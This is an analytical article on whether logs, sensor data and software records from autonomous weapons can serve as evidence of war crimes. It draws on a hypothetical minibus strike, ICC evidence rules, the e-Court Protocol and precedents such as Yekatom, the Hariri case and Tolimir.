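# Logs and sensor records from autonomous weapons as evidence of war crimes

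## What do autonomous weapons record, and what could it prove?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons record where they go, what their sensors detect, what their software computes and what their operators order. After a strike that kills civilians, these records may be the most detailed account of the minutes before it, but the armed force under suspicion usually makes and holds them.

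Prosecutors have long relied on military material. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) uses the term "battlefield evidence" for information and material that armed forces obtain during operations and that is later used in criminal proceedings. The main evidence at Nuremberg was the German state's own records. Allied personnel could seize hundreds of tons of them because the Allies occupied the whole country. A prosecutor who wants the records of a drone strike will rarely have that kind of access, and Wells notes that armed forces classify almost everything they collect.

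### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot by itself, as long as the operator decides what to hit. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If a weapon selects targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the directive calls it operator-supervised and counts it as autonomous. The directive also defines an operator as a person, so a human must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, as Sari (2026) points out.

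Diplomats have settled on a similar definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) described a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries behind the text at 128. In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded the understanding that a group of targets is "specific" only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined it themselves. If they name a class of objects and the machine picks from within it, the machine is autonomous. The American wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum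 of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

A weapon's hardware often does not show whether it is acting autonomously or under an operator's control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that operators still make the final decision on each target. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a harder case. Its maker says that a human operator controls it in precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report on Libya described attacks by these drones without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the maker disputes. A record of what the operators sent, and when, could settle such a dispute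 in a way that examining the drone's design could not.

### The minibus case

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives onto a target. The munition flies for 10 minutes and writes 100 records a second, 60,000 in all. Then it hits a minibus carrying civilians. The army says that the software identified a military truck and that an operator approved the strike.

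The army says the munition was operating semi-autonomously when it struck. If nobody approved the strike or selected that vehicle beforehand, then the munition selected the minibus itself, and a prosecutor would turn to the people who configured and launched it. Whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore depends on what is in the records.

### The layers of data

A log is a system's time-ordered record of its own states, inputs, decisions and commands. A sensor record is data captured from the outside world, such as video, radar returns or satellite positions. Anyone with the munition's video can judge whether the vehicle was a minibus. A log entry that reads "truck, 0.91", if genuine, shows what the software computed but does not establish what was on the road.

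Raw sensor data is the bottom layer, and all of the software's outputs about the target derive from it. It takes up a lot of storage, so designers may store it separately, keep only part of it or keep none. The next layer is position and flight state, which includes location, altitude, speed, tilt and heading. Investigators can use it to reconstruct the flight and time the dive. Much of this layer is an estimate, since flight software typically combines satellite fixes with readings from other instruments.

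The next layer of records contains the software's detections. A detection program marks an object in an image, gives it a label such as "truck" and attaches a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.91 means that the program is right 91 times in 100 only if someone has tested it and found that it is. The sequence of detections can matter more than the last one. A program that labelled a vehicle "truck" in one frame and "bus" in the next was less consistent than one that kept the label "truck" for a minute, even if both ended with the same score.

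Target selection is the step after detection at which one object, or one specific group, is chosen for attack. A full log would record the object chosen, the rule the software applied and the alternatives it passed over. Operator commands and approvals are a further layer of the record. They cover the launch, the search area, the permitted target types, and the approval or the order to abort, each with a time and a user account. An approval is much more useful to an investigator alongside a copy of what was on the operator's screen.

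Communications data shows what each end of the radio link sent and received, how late messages arrived, and when the link dropped. An order to abort can leave the ground station and never reach the munition, so the records at the two ends may differ even though both are accurate. The last layer is the version of the software and of the detection model, along with their settings, such as the minimum score at which the munition may treat an object as a target. Without it, nobody can run the same video through the same program to check whether it outputs "truck" again.

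### What a small drone stores today

Makers of military munitions seldom publish their log formats, but some civilian formats are open. PX4 is open-source flight control software that many drones run on Pixhawk circuit boards. PX4's *ULog File Format* describes how the software writes a flight log. Each file opens with a 16-byte header that holds the time logging began. A section of definitions follows, which can include the software and hardware versions, a vehicle identifier and the value of each setting. PX4's published code writes the version information at the start of each file, before any flight data. The rest of the file contains sensor readings, the pilot's radio inputs, processor load, and the software's running estimate of the drone's position and motion, with times in microseconds. If a setting changes in flight, the log records the new value. If the device is too slow and loses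 messages, it can mark the gap and give its length in milliseconds.

That covers a good part of the layers above, and the design is sensible for an engineer investigating a crash. It is less suited to a court, because the specification lists no message type for a hash or a digital signature, the usual means of showing that a file is unaltered. It does provide markers that help a reader resume after a corrupted passage, but these would not reveal forgery. A program can also append data, such as a crash report, to an existing log, and reading software must then treat the addition as part of the original. The specification does not require records of detections or approvals, but it allows them, because each file describes its own message types and a manufacturer can define new ones. Keeping no record of detections would therefore be a design choice in a weapon built on such software.

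In *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, Kumar and Kothari (2023) tested what an investigator can recover by staging the capture of a home-built, 2.36-kilogram Pixhawk drone on a spying flight and taking it apart. The log on its memory card showed a flight of 2 minutes 26 seconds over 295.1 metres. The charge left in the battery gave a rough independent check on that distance, since it implied a range of at most 441 metres. The autopilot's internal memory still held the mission plan, which is evidence of what somebody meant the drone to do. The plan included an instruction to hover for five seconds at certain points so that the camera could take good pictures.

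The drone's log began only when the drone was armed for flight, about 481 seconds after power-on, so it didn't cover the first eight minutes. An owner can also switch logging off. The photographs were stored on a separate card inside the camera and had no location data, so they had to be matched to the flight path by their time stamps. If the munition in the minibus case worked this way, its 60,000 records could be complete and still include no picture of the minibus and no record of what the crew did to the settings before launch.

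### What a prosecutor must prove

Civilian deaths alone are not a war crime. According to a Just Security article on investigating military AI, an investigator has to work out whether the harm was a foreseen risk that the law permits, something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or something people could have foreseen and prevented. Only the last points towards a violation, and a criminal conviction requires more than a violation. Besides the existence of an armed conflict, the prosecutor has to prove an act, a state of mind and, if the accused is a commander, a link between the commander and the crime.

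The act might be an attack directed at civilians. The state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element, is harder to establish. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) states that people could be criminally responsible if they use such a weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is enough. This matters for autonomous weapons because someone who sends a munition with a poor detection program over a busy road may neither want civilians to die nor be sure that they will. Even if a log proved that this person had lowered the required confidence score from 0.9 to 0.4, the court might acquit if it decided that recklessness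 was not enough.

A commander may be liable for ordering a crime or through command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, command responsibility applies to a military commander who knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. With autonomous weapons, the chain linking people to a crime is longer and less familiar. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could help trace conduct back to particular people, but add that the practical effects are poorly understood.

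Each layer of data bears on these elements, and in the minibus case each could help either side.

| Layer | Bears on | Could support a conviction | Could help clear an accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Act, state of mind | Clear video of a minibus reached the operator's screen | Dust or darkness made the vehicle look like a truck |
| Position and flight state | Act | The dive ends where and when the minibus exploded | The munition was elsewhere, and another weapon hit the minibus |
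| Detections and scores | State of mind | The operator could see the label flicker between "truck" and "bus" | The operator saw a steady "truck" with a high score |
| Target selection | Act, state of mind | The operator marked the minibus by hand | The operator marked a real truck and the software later switched |
| Commands and approvals | State of mind, link to commander | A commander ordered the strike after a warning | The operator sent an order to abort |
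| Communications | State of mind, link to commander | Reports of earlier mistakes reached the commander, who carried on | The link failed before the video arrived |
| Version and settings | State of mind, link to commander | The commander fielded a version that had failed its tests | The fault was new, in a version that had passed |

Much of the value lies in the order of entries across layers. Suppose the approval is record 59,400, six seconds before impact, and the first image of the vehicle reached the operator at record 59,350. The army's statement that an operator approved the strike would then be true, but the operator would have had only half a second to look. That might count against the operator, or against the commander whose procedure left no time for judgment, and the log alone cannot show which. It also cannot show who was in the minibus. Some important decisions may also come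 long before the first record because, according to the Just Security article, programmers and engineers settle part of a pre-programmed weapon's behaviour in advance. For those decisions, a prosecutor needs test reports, training files and witnesses.

### Authentic, intact and true

All of this holds only if the records are what the army says they are. Courts have rules for deciding whether they are, and those rules depend on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

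A record is authentic if it is what it is said to be and comes from the source it is said to come from. The minibus log, for example, is authentic if that munition wrote it on that flight. A record has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment, so a file doctored on Monday can still have integrity from Tuesday onward. A record is reliable to the extent that its content can be trusted to be true. If the software mistook a minibus for a truck, even an authentic, unaltered log is unreliable about the target.

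Two tools from cryptography help with the first two qualities but not the third. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice it changes if any part of the data changes. If the army gives a court the log's hash on the day of the strike and someone later edits record 59,400, the edited file will no longer match. A digital signature is a value computed from data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. If the munition signs its log with a key stored inside it, an investigator can confirm that the file came from whoever holds that key. In the minibus case the army holds the key, so a valid signature would rule out forgery by a stranger but not by the army itself.

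## What must a tribunal be satisfied of before it relies on a digital record?

No international rules deal specifically with digital evidence, according to the Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*. If the army in the minibus case handed its log to the International Criminal Court (ICC), the judges would assess it under the same general rules as a letter or a photograph. Those rules leave most of the decision to the judges.

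### The court's rules

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute lets judges at the International Criminal Court decide whether an item of evidence is relevant and whether to admit it. Among other things, they consider its probative value (how much it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact) and the prejudice, or harm to a fair trial, that it could cause. In the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, the judges drew a three-part test from the article. According to ICC Forum's summary, they asked whether an item was relevant, whether it had probative value, and whether that value outweighed the prejudice it might cause.

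The article does not mention authenticity, integrity or chain of custody (the documented history of who held an item, when, and what they did to it), but all three matter because they affect probative value. For example, a log that somebody typed up a week after the strike proves little about the flight.

Rule 63(2) of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence allows judges to "assess freely" all the evidence the parties submit. The drafters settled on free assessment as a compromise and, according to the Case Matrix Network commentary, could not agree to name reliability as a factor. Rule 63(4) forbids judges to make corroboration a legal requirement for proving a crime, so a single log could in principle be enough. Under Rule 64, a party must object to an item when the other side submits it, and may object later only in exceptional cases, if it did not know of the problem. That exception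 could matter for a log, since an expert may find a fault only after months of work on the file.

Article 69(7) requires judges to exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Suppose interrogators beat an operator until he gave up the password to the army server that held a log. The log might still be reliable, since the beating would not alter it, but the judges could exclude it to protect the integrity of the trial. If an officer instead leaked the log in breach of a national secrecy law, that breach alone would not trigger the article.

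Article 69(7) is hard to use against forgery because it concerns how evidence was obtained, not whether it is genuine. Lawyers for Alfred Yekatom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, tried to use it against evidence that they said was fabricated. According to an ICC document, they argued that failures in the prosecution's investigation violated the Rome Statute and led directly to the gathering of the false material.

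### Evidence goes in first

ICC judges usually accept an item of evidence without first ruling on its admissibility. Under this submission approach, the chamber recognises the item as formally submitted, and the judges consider its admissibility and weight when they prepare the judgment. Under the admission approach, judges rule on each item as it arrives. Chambers that follow the submission approach still decide on mandatory exclusions, such as those under Article 69(7), when an item is submitted. Karnavas explains in *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence* that practice also varies from trial to trial because chambers normally adopt their own guidelines on evidence.

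Item-by-item rulings would take a long time in a trial like that of Yekatom and Ngaïssona, where 19,590 documentary items were submitted (Hohler, 2026, *Evidence in International Criminal Trials*). But under the submission approach, lawyers learn little about what the judges value until the judgment comes out. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) makes this point and calls the approach a "laissez-faire model". Even in the judgment, the judges may discuss a particular item only briefly. A prosecutor with the minibus log would have to decide how much expert analysis to pay for without knowing how much would satisfy the judges.

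The burden of proof depends on the type of objection. In a 2021 decision in the case of Al Hassan, who was on trial for crimes in Timbuktu, the judges held that the side introducing the evidence bears the burden if its admissibility is challenged under Article 69(4), while the side seeking to exclude it bears the burden under Article 69(7).

### What a gap in custody costs

Judges treat chain of custody as one consideration among several. According to the Asser Institute, when nobody has examined the original source of an item in court, ICC chambers consider the item's contents, its provenance or author, the author's role in the events, the reported chain of custody from creation to submission, and any other relevant information. A gap in custody therefore usually lowers an item's weight rather than excluding it.

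The 2024 judgment in the Al Hassan case shows how other evidence can make up for a lack of authentication. McDermott and colleagues recount that the defence challenged the authenticity and integrity of some prosecution videos that had not been formally authenticated, but the judges found them reliable. A witness had identified the locations in some of the videos, and a geolocation expert had independently identified the same likely places. Another expert had used the files' metadata, the information stored with a file about its origin and history, to show when they were last modified. Other videos, which had been authenticated, showed similar scenes.

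Witness testimony works well for authenticating video because a witness can recognise a street. Hardly anyone could confirm from memory that an approval came six seconds before impact rather than sixteen, so a gap in a log's chain of custody is harder to make up for.

The gap may also hurt the prosecution more than the defence. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges might refuse to convict on the minibus log if it sat for two weeks on a server where unnamed officers could edit it. An accused operator only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and the same log might be enough for that, despite the gap, if nothing contradicted it.

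Judges' freedom to weigh flawed evidence has limits. In *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, which the Asser Institute lists among the European Court of Human Rights' fair-trial cases, the national authorities relied on an incomplete and possibly manipulated copy of a video of alleged ill-treatment and never obtained the original. A court that accepted a 20-second clip of the minibus strike without asking for the full recording would risk the same criticism.

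The relevant rulings are scattered across long judgments, so a team at Leiden University collected them in the Leiden Guidelines (2022), a primer on how international criminal courts have handled digitally derived evidence. The Guidelines draw on selected judgments and case documents up to December 2021. *Using the Leiden Guidelines to Address Key Issues in Digitally Derived Evidence* (Opinio Juris, 2022) states that courts treated such evidence inconsistently at best, and at worst had no useful guidance.

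The Leiden Guidelines typically state a principle and the cases behind it. Under the entry on *Intercepts*, corroborating evidence can strengthen the reliability and authenticity of an intercepted conversation. In a case it cites from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the defence objected that many national courts distrust tape recordings because people can tamper with them. The judges replied that their own rules were "more generous". The Guidelines do not claim to be comprehensive or to set out current best practice. Since they come from past cases, they can help with a weapon's log only by analogy.

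### The American comparison

American federal courts screen evidence earlier, because a judge decides what a jury may see. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. This standard is easy to meet, and federal judges, too, usually treat gaps in the chain of custody as affecting an item's weight rather than its admissibility.

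Since December 2017, two further rules have let a written certificate replace a live witness on authenticity. A qualified person can certify under Rule 902(13) that an electronic system produces accurate results and that a record came from it, or under Rule 902(14) that data copied from a device matches the original, normally by comparing hashes. In the minibus case, the person best qualified to certify the munition's log might well be an engineer in the army under suspicion.

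Neither certificate would establish whether the software correctly identified the vehicle as a truck. In August 2025, the US judiciary's rules committee published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence and invited comments until February 2026. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert must meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony if the same evidence from a witness would need expert support. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. A detection program's "truck, 0.91" is much more like an expert's opinion than a thermometer reading, so the draft would probably cover it. On the ordinary timetable, no such rule could take effect before December 2027.

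### What ICC judges think

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Eleven were sitting judges, on a court that normally has 18, and one had recently retired. The researchers met most of them in The Hague and spoke to four by Zoom. All were promised anonymity. Two researchers independently coded every transcript, looking for themes in the judges' answers rather than starting from a hypothesis.

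The interviews were about user-generated evidence, which ordinary people record on personal devices and which later appears in legal proceedings. Ten of the judges mentioned video. Five valued it as a visual account of a crime made in real time, and four thought it could replace some live witnesses. The judges' worries included the volume of material, the pace of technology, and the cost of the databases and experts the court would need. One judge feared that defence teams would lack the resources to go through thousands of videos.

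Almost all of the judges wanted to know who the source was. One called this "the first port of call", and another warned that a person filming a scene may have a motive. Several also preferred not to rely on a single piece of evidence. One judge, asked about misinformation, said that no case would be built entirely on such material and that one piece could cause serious trouble on appeal if something went wrong with it.

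Nine of the twelve judges in the study already knew the term "deepfake", which refers to images, audio or video generated by AI. Two of the other three first came across it in the study's paperwork. Four of the twelve said outright that a deepfake would have to be excluded. The ICC has no rule specifically against inauthentic material, although judges could find that such material has no probative value.

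The researchers also asked about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty party gains because awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine footage as fake. The judges were not very concerned. One said that a party would need a reasonable basis for claiming that an item had been tampered with. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, where Russia pointed to signs of "potential" fakery in a photograph. The court held that this fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

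The judges differed slightly over who should prove authenticity, and when. One thought the party relying on an item must prove it is real. Another thought it wasteful to demand technical proof for every item and would ask for it only when there was doubt. Eleven of the 12 saw no need for new admissibility rules. They expected lawyers not to submit material they knew was fake, and to challenge the other side's evidence when they had suspicions.

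This is fairly reassuring for phone videos, but less so for a weapon's log. A prosecutor who argued only that the army could have edited record 59,400 might be in much the same position as Russia was with the photograph. Honest lawyers would not be enough either, because the army could give both sides the same false file without either knowing. But the judges' interest in the source would help the prosecutor, since the army has an obvious reason to lie.

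The study has limits even for video. The interviewers told one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of footage used in war crimes trials, which may have influenced the answers that followed. Video generators have also improved greatly since the last interview.

### What the e-Court Protocol asks for

The ICC's *Unified Technical protocol (“E-court Protocol”) for the provision of evidence* sets detailed technical rules for how parties number, format and describe the electronic files they submit. The judges in the Mahamat Said case adopted the current text by email on 11 May 2023, in the *Decision adopting an updated E-court protocol* (2023).

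A party that submits an electronic file must supply a table of information about it. The "Digital Signature" field is actually for a hash, which anyone can compute without a secret key. The chain-of-custody field lists everyone who held the item, in date order, but has no place for what they did with it. A court would need that information if an army technician had opened the minibus log and saved it again. The table also has no field for the tool used to copy the file or for a record of the copying. The file's main date comes from its "last modified" property, which for the minibus log could be days after the strike.

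The protocol specifies MD5 for the hash, a function that cryptographers broke in 2004 by showing how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. A person who creates the original can prepare two such files, lodge one, and later produce the other, although it is still impractical to make a file that matches somebody else's. In the minibus case the army creates the original, so it is the party best placed to exploit the weakness. The latest update left the MD5 field unchanged; the changes listed in the ICC's *Explanatory Note* (2023) concern file formats and numbering.

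Parties may submit files in their original format but must convert anything they want to use in the courtroom to a standard format. Video can become an MPEG-4 file at 2 megabits per second, which may blur the detail that distinguishes a minibus from a truck. The minibus log's 60,000 records would become page images or a PDF, filling 1,200 pages at 50 records a page. A converted copy will not match the original's hash, so an expert needs the original file to check the log. Under the protocol, the party that collected the file is responsible for preserving it.

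### Quick's proposal

In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (July 2026), Quick argues that the court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. OTPLink, the prosecutor's online evidence portal, opened in May 2023 and by October 2024 had received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files. Quick thinks the court's flexible rules, which made sense when evidence from war zones was scarce, have become a liability now that such evidence is abundant and easy to fake.

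Quick reads Article 69(4) of the Statute as already requiring authentication, because evidence that nobody can show to be authentic, unaltered or correctly attributed has no probative value. Article 67 gives the accused a right to challenge the evidence, and Quick argues that this right has no practical effect if the prosecution cannot produce a hash and a record of how the file was acquired.

Quick also wants new standards, under which an acquisition log would record the source device, the date and time, the tools and the investigator, and include a hash made with SHA-256, a much stronger function than MD5. Audit logs would record everything people later did with the file. The court would distinguish originals from documented copies, edited versions and files compressed by a social media platform, and score each item on how well its history was documented. If investigators could not follow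 the full procedure, they would have to explain why and record how the file reached them. The standard would be "graduated, not binary", so the court would give more weight to better-documented items.

The e-Court Protocol's metadata has fields for hashes and chain of custody, although Quick says it leaves them out. The fields are weak, however, and Quick is right that the protocol does not require an acquisition log.

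The most serious objection to strict standards is that they would shut out victims and small organisations. People who film an attack on their phones rarely have forensic training, and messaging apps and social media sites may strip the metadata from what they send. Quick replies that the standards would affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. Judges would still admit a phone video with no metadata or custody record, but they would take the missing documentation into account.

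This reply conflicts with Quick's own reading of Article 69(4), under which a video with no metadata and no traceable history "is not probative". If that were right, judges would have good reason to exclude the video or give it no weight. The graduated standard is easier to defend without that claim, as a way for judges to be open about what they already do when they weigh evidence. It would also let the parties know in advance what sort of documentation counts, which the submission approach does not.

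Even on those terms, small organisations could lose out, because evidence given very little weight may help them no more than excluded evidence. In the minibus case, a villager's phone video of the strike might reach the court through a messaging app, with no metadata and no record of who had forwarded it. The army's log could arrive with a SHA-256 hash, an acquisition log and a named officer for every transfer. The army would score far better on documentation, although its paperwork might begin only after its own technicians had copied the file from the munition.

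## How have courts treated records made by machines?

Even if the army's log in the minibus case had perfect paperwork, judges would still have to decide how far to trust the machine that produced it. The closest precedents concern phone records, aerial images and drone video. Courts have been fairly willing to rely on these, usually because the party that kept the record was not under suspicion or because other evidence supported the same conclusion.

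### Call data at the ICC

On 24 July 2025, the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of war crimes and crimes against humanity in the Central African Republic. The evidence included call data records, which telephone companies generate automatically. These records show which numbers were in contact, when, and through which mast. The judges had about 104 items of call data and related material from four companies, and used them as evidence that particular people had been in contact at particular times.

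The judges held that such records can "generally be presumed reliable", and Irving and Rewald set out the reasons in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*. Automated processes generate, transfer and check the records in the ordinary course of business, and people with enough expertise oversee their collection. The judges added that nobody can alter the raw records, and that the network benefits from keeping accurate records. A party can rebut the presumption by showing specific irregularities in how the records were collected, stored, formatted or transmitted. It would not be enough to say that digital files are easy to edit.

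The judges also separated authenticity from reliability. They accepted the records as authentic because they saw no reason to doubt that the files matched those the Central African authorities had obtained from the companies, or that the custody history in the metadata was valid. The records came in different formats, and companies may have produced some for billing and others for tax or litigation, but in the judges' view this did not make some "more genuine" than others. They treated questions about what a record is, who wrote it and how it was created as questions of reliability.

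This is an unusual distinction, since a record's source is normally part of its authenticity. *The 2013 Salzburg Workshop on Cyber Investigations* (Ashouri, Bowers and Warden, 2014) distinguishes the terms differently again, using authentication for whether anyone has manipulated an item and reliability for whether the item is what it purports to be. The choice of label has practical effects. If a prosecutor argued that the minibus log came from a different munition, the ICC judges' approach would treat that as a challenge to the log's reliability, and the prosecutor might have to overcome the presumption to succeed.

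Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, reads the judgment as presuming authenticity as well, if the records were obtained through lawful procedures and supported by a technical witness. On either reading, call data alone cannot prove very much. The judges said it does not show who was using a phone, or that two identified people actually spoke to each other. They were similarly careful with some 943 items of Facebook evidence, which they thought had little probative value without testimony from someone who had written the post, taken part in the exchange or otherwise known about the contents. A weapon's log would also not establish who was using the system. The approval at record 59,400 might carry an operator's user name, but someone else could have been at the screen.

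Ngaïssona's lawyers called their own expert on call data, Duncan Brown, a former Vodafone network manager who estimated that he had worked on 300 to 350 cases for the prosecution in Britain. The ICC's *Trial Hearing* (2024) transcript shows how he tests such records, starting with the chain of custody. Telephone companies normally supply a PDF, which is hard to edit, and an editable file that analysis software can process. Brown works on the editable file and checks it against the PDF if something looks wrong. Without the PDF or a clear custody history, he could still analyse the data but would be more cautious in his conclusions. The judges' remark that nobody can alter raw call data may be true inside a company's systems, but analysts usually work on an editable copy.

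Brown also doubted that some of the material was call data in the normal sense. He said the next day that nobody could be certain what it was without a statement of its origin, according to the ICC's *Trial Hearing* (2024) transcript. The presumption allows for specific doubts of this kind.

How much irregularity it takes to rebut the presumption is unclear, but the judges' treatment of Ngaïssona's Yahoo emails gives some idea. The defence pointed to inconsistent formatting, wrong time stamps and possible alterations. The judges accepted that the emails had anomalies but found no pattern that affected the collection as a whole, so they weighed the emails alongside the other evidence. Heinze worries that when judges combine authenticity, reliability and probative value in one assessment, the defence may be unable in practice to dispute the evidence, even though it still has the right to.

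The Yekatom Defence's *Defense motion to exclude* (2020) had earlier sought to exclude all of Yekatom's call location data under the exclusion rule in Article 69(7). The prosecution had already used the data before trial to show where he was at important moments. Call data still featured prominently in the judgment five years after the motion. An ICC filing shows that the case then went to appeal, so the trial judges' position on the presumption may not be final.

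### The Hariri phone networks

The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried a case that depended far more heavily on call data. On 14 February 2005, a bomb in Beirut killed Rafik Hariri, the former prime minister, and 21 others. Nobody could identify the attackers by sight, so prosecutors built the case against Ayyash and others from patterns in phone use, and gave each group of phones a colour. The users of the six "red" phones mostly called each other, followed Hariri's movements for weeks, and stopped using the phones about two minutes before the explosion.

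The harder step was attaching names to the phones. Prosecutors looked for a network phone that kept connecting to the same masts, at about the same times, as a personal phone whose owner they could identify. One such match means little, because thousands of people may use the same mast. But if two phones travel together across a country for weeks, and are never in distant places at the same time, one person was probably carrying both. This inference relies on many records, and a few missing or misplaced ones could weaken it.

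The raw data consisted of billions of entries in long strings of numbers and symbols. According to the Leiden Guidelines' *Call Data Records*, the judges declined to admit it in that form. The prosecution instead produced call sequence tables, each listing one number's calls in date order, with the other number involved and other details from the records. The judges wanted at least one witness to explain where the tables came from before ruling on whether to admit them. They were right to ask, because an analyst makes such a table from a machine's record. An army's printout of the minibus log would be similar.

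In the main legal challenge, lawyers for one of the accused (Oneissi Defence, 2015) asked the judges to reject the tables, arguing that investigators had breached international standards in gathering the underlying data. A United Nations commission and then the tribunal's prosecutors had obtained Lebanese call records without a judge's authorisation. The trial judges ruled in May 2015 that the transfer was lawful, and the appeal judges agreed in July. Both rulings were about privacy and legal powers, so a win for the defence might have kept the records out without showing that any of them were wrong.

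In August 2020, the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted three other men. They acquitted one of the three, Hassan Merhi, because they were not satisfied that he had used a "green" phone that was central to the case against him. In March 2022, the appeal judges decided on the same evidence that Merhi had used the phone, and they convicted him and Oneissi, another of the three. The two groups of judges could disagree about who had used the phone without finding any fault in the phone records.

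De Arcos Tejerizo (2023) argues in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* that if prosecutors present a report on selected call records, the defence needs to see the records they left out and how they made the selection. Otherwise it cannot show that the selection was misleading. In the minibus case, the army could hand over 600 genuine records from the last six seconds and leave out the earlier ones, in which the label kept switching between "truck" and "bus".

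### The American images of Srebrenica

The phone companies in these cases were willing to explain their records. The United States would not explain the aerial images it gave to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Prosecutors used those images in several trials over the killing of thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica in July 1995. Some showed freshly dug earth. If a field is undisturbed in one image and dug up in another taken days later, somebody dug there between the two dates.

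The American government supplied the images under a tribunal rule that protects confidential sources, on condition that nobody asked in court how it had made them. Wells describes a similar practice between states, in which an agency that receives intelligence shares it only with the consent of the state that supplied it. Zdravko Tolimir, a senior Bosnian Serb intelligence officer who represented himself at trial, objected that there was no evidence of where the images came from, how the Americans had produced them, or whether anyone had edited them. A court would first ask the same questions about a weapon's video.

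The judges relied on the images anyway, and convicted Tolimir in December 2012. They also had a great deal of other evidence. Investigators dug where the images showed disturbed ground and found bodies, which were evidence of the killings whether or not the people who supplied the images were honest. Survivors described the executions, and the Bosnian Serb army's own vehicle records showed digging machinery near some of the sites.

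The tribunal reasoned similarly about intercepted radio conversations in the same trial. The Leiden Guidelines record that the judges accepted that tampering was theoretically possible, but found that independent corroboration and the overwhelming weight of the other evidence showed the intercepts were genuine. Sometimes several operators had intercepted the same message, so the judges could check those intercepts against each other.

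Tolimir is an encouraging precedent for a prosecutor who has a secret military record and a lot of other evidence, but the other evidence in that case could not fully confirm the record. Exhumation proves that there was a grave in a particular field, but it dates the digging much less exactly, so the date on the image mattered. In the minibus case, wreckage could confirm where the munition hit, but not that the operator had half a second to look at the vehicle before approving the strike. The most valuable entries in a weapon's log may be those that physical evidence cannot confirm.

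A Spanish court was less accepting of evidence from a provider that withheld its methods. Computer Weekly reports that the provincial court in València acquitted several people of drug trafficking in a case based solely on messages police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. The defendants had been refused the raw data, so their experts could not test whether the messages were reliable or authentic. The two outcomes are compatible because the Spanish prosecutors had only the intercepted data, whereas the judges in Tolimir could have set aside the aerial images and still had a substantial case.

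The Americans also had no obvious reason to protect Tolimir or to frame him for killings that so much other evidence confirmed. Tolimir would probably have disputed their neutrality, but they were not on trial. If an army attached the same conditions to the minibus log, it would want judges to trust a suspect's record without asking how the suspect had made it.

### Drone footage in Kerzhaev

The Ukrainian case of Kerzhaev involved drone footage, which is much closer to a munition's video. Intercepts, shell casings and witnesses corroborated it. Video from above may show people falling, but it rarely shows a face and never shows an order. An intercept can supply the order, casings can show what kind of weapon was fired and from where, and a witness can say who the victims were.

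Most of this has a counterpart in the minibus case. A loitering munition leaves fragments rather than casings, and some may carry part numbers. The villager's phone video could show the moment of impact. If another armed force was listening to the radio link, it might have recorded what passed between the munition and its crew. If that force was the army's enemy, it would have its own interest in the verdict. Matching records from hostile sides are better evidence than matching records from the same side, because enemies are unlikely to have coordinated a lie.

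Corroboration was common in international trials before these judgments. Ashouri and colleagues found that international courts had rarely admitted digital information as direct evidence and had more often used it to support other evidence, such as live testimony. The presumption in Yekatom and Ngaïssona gives machine records a somewhat higher standing. Some well-known failures suggest that courts should be careful about extending it.

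### When the trusted record was wrong

In 2019, Danish police found that the software they used to convert phone companies' raw data into a readable form had been leaving some of it out. Another fault linked some phones to the wrong masts, which could place an innocent person near a crime. The authorities ordered a review of about 10,700 cases going back to 2012. The director of public prosecutions stopped prosecutors from using phone location data in court for two months, and more than 30 people were released from pre-trial detention.

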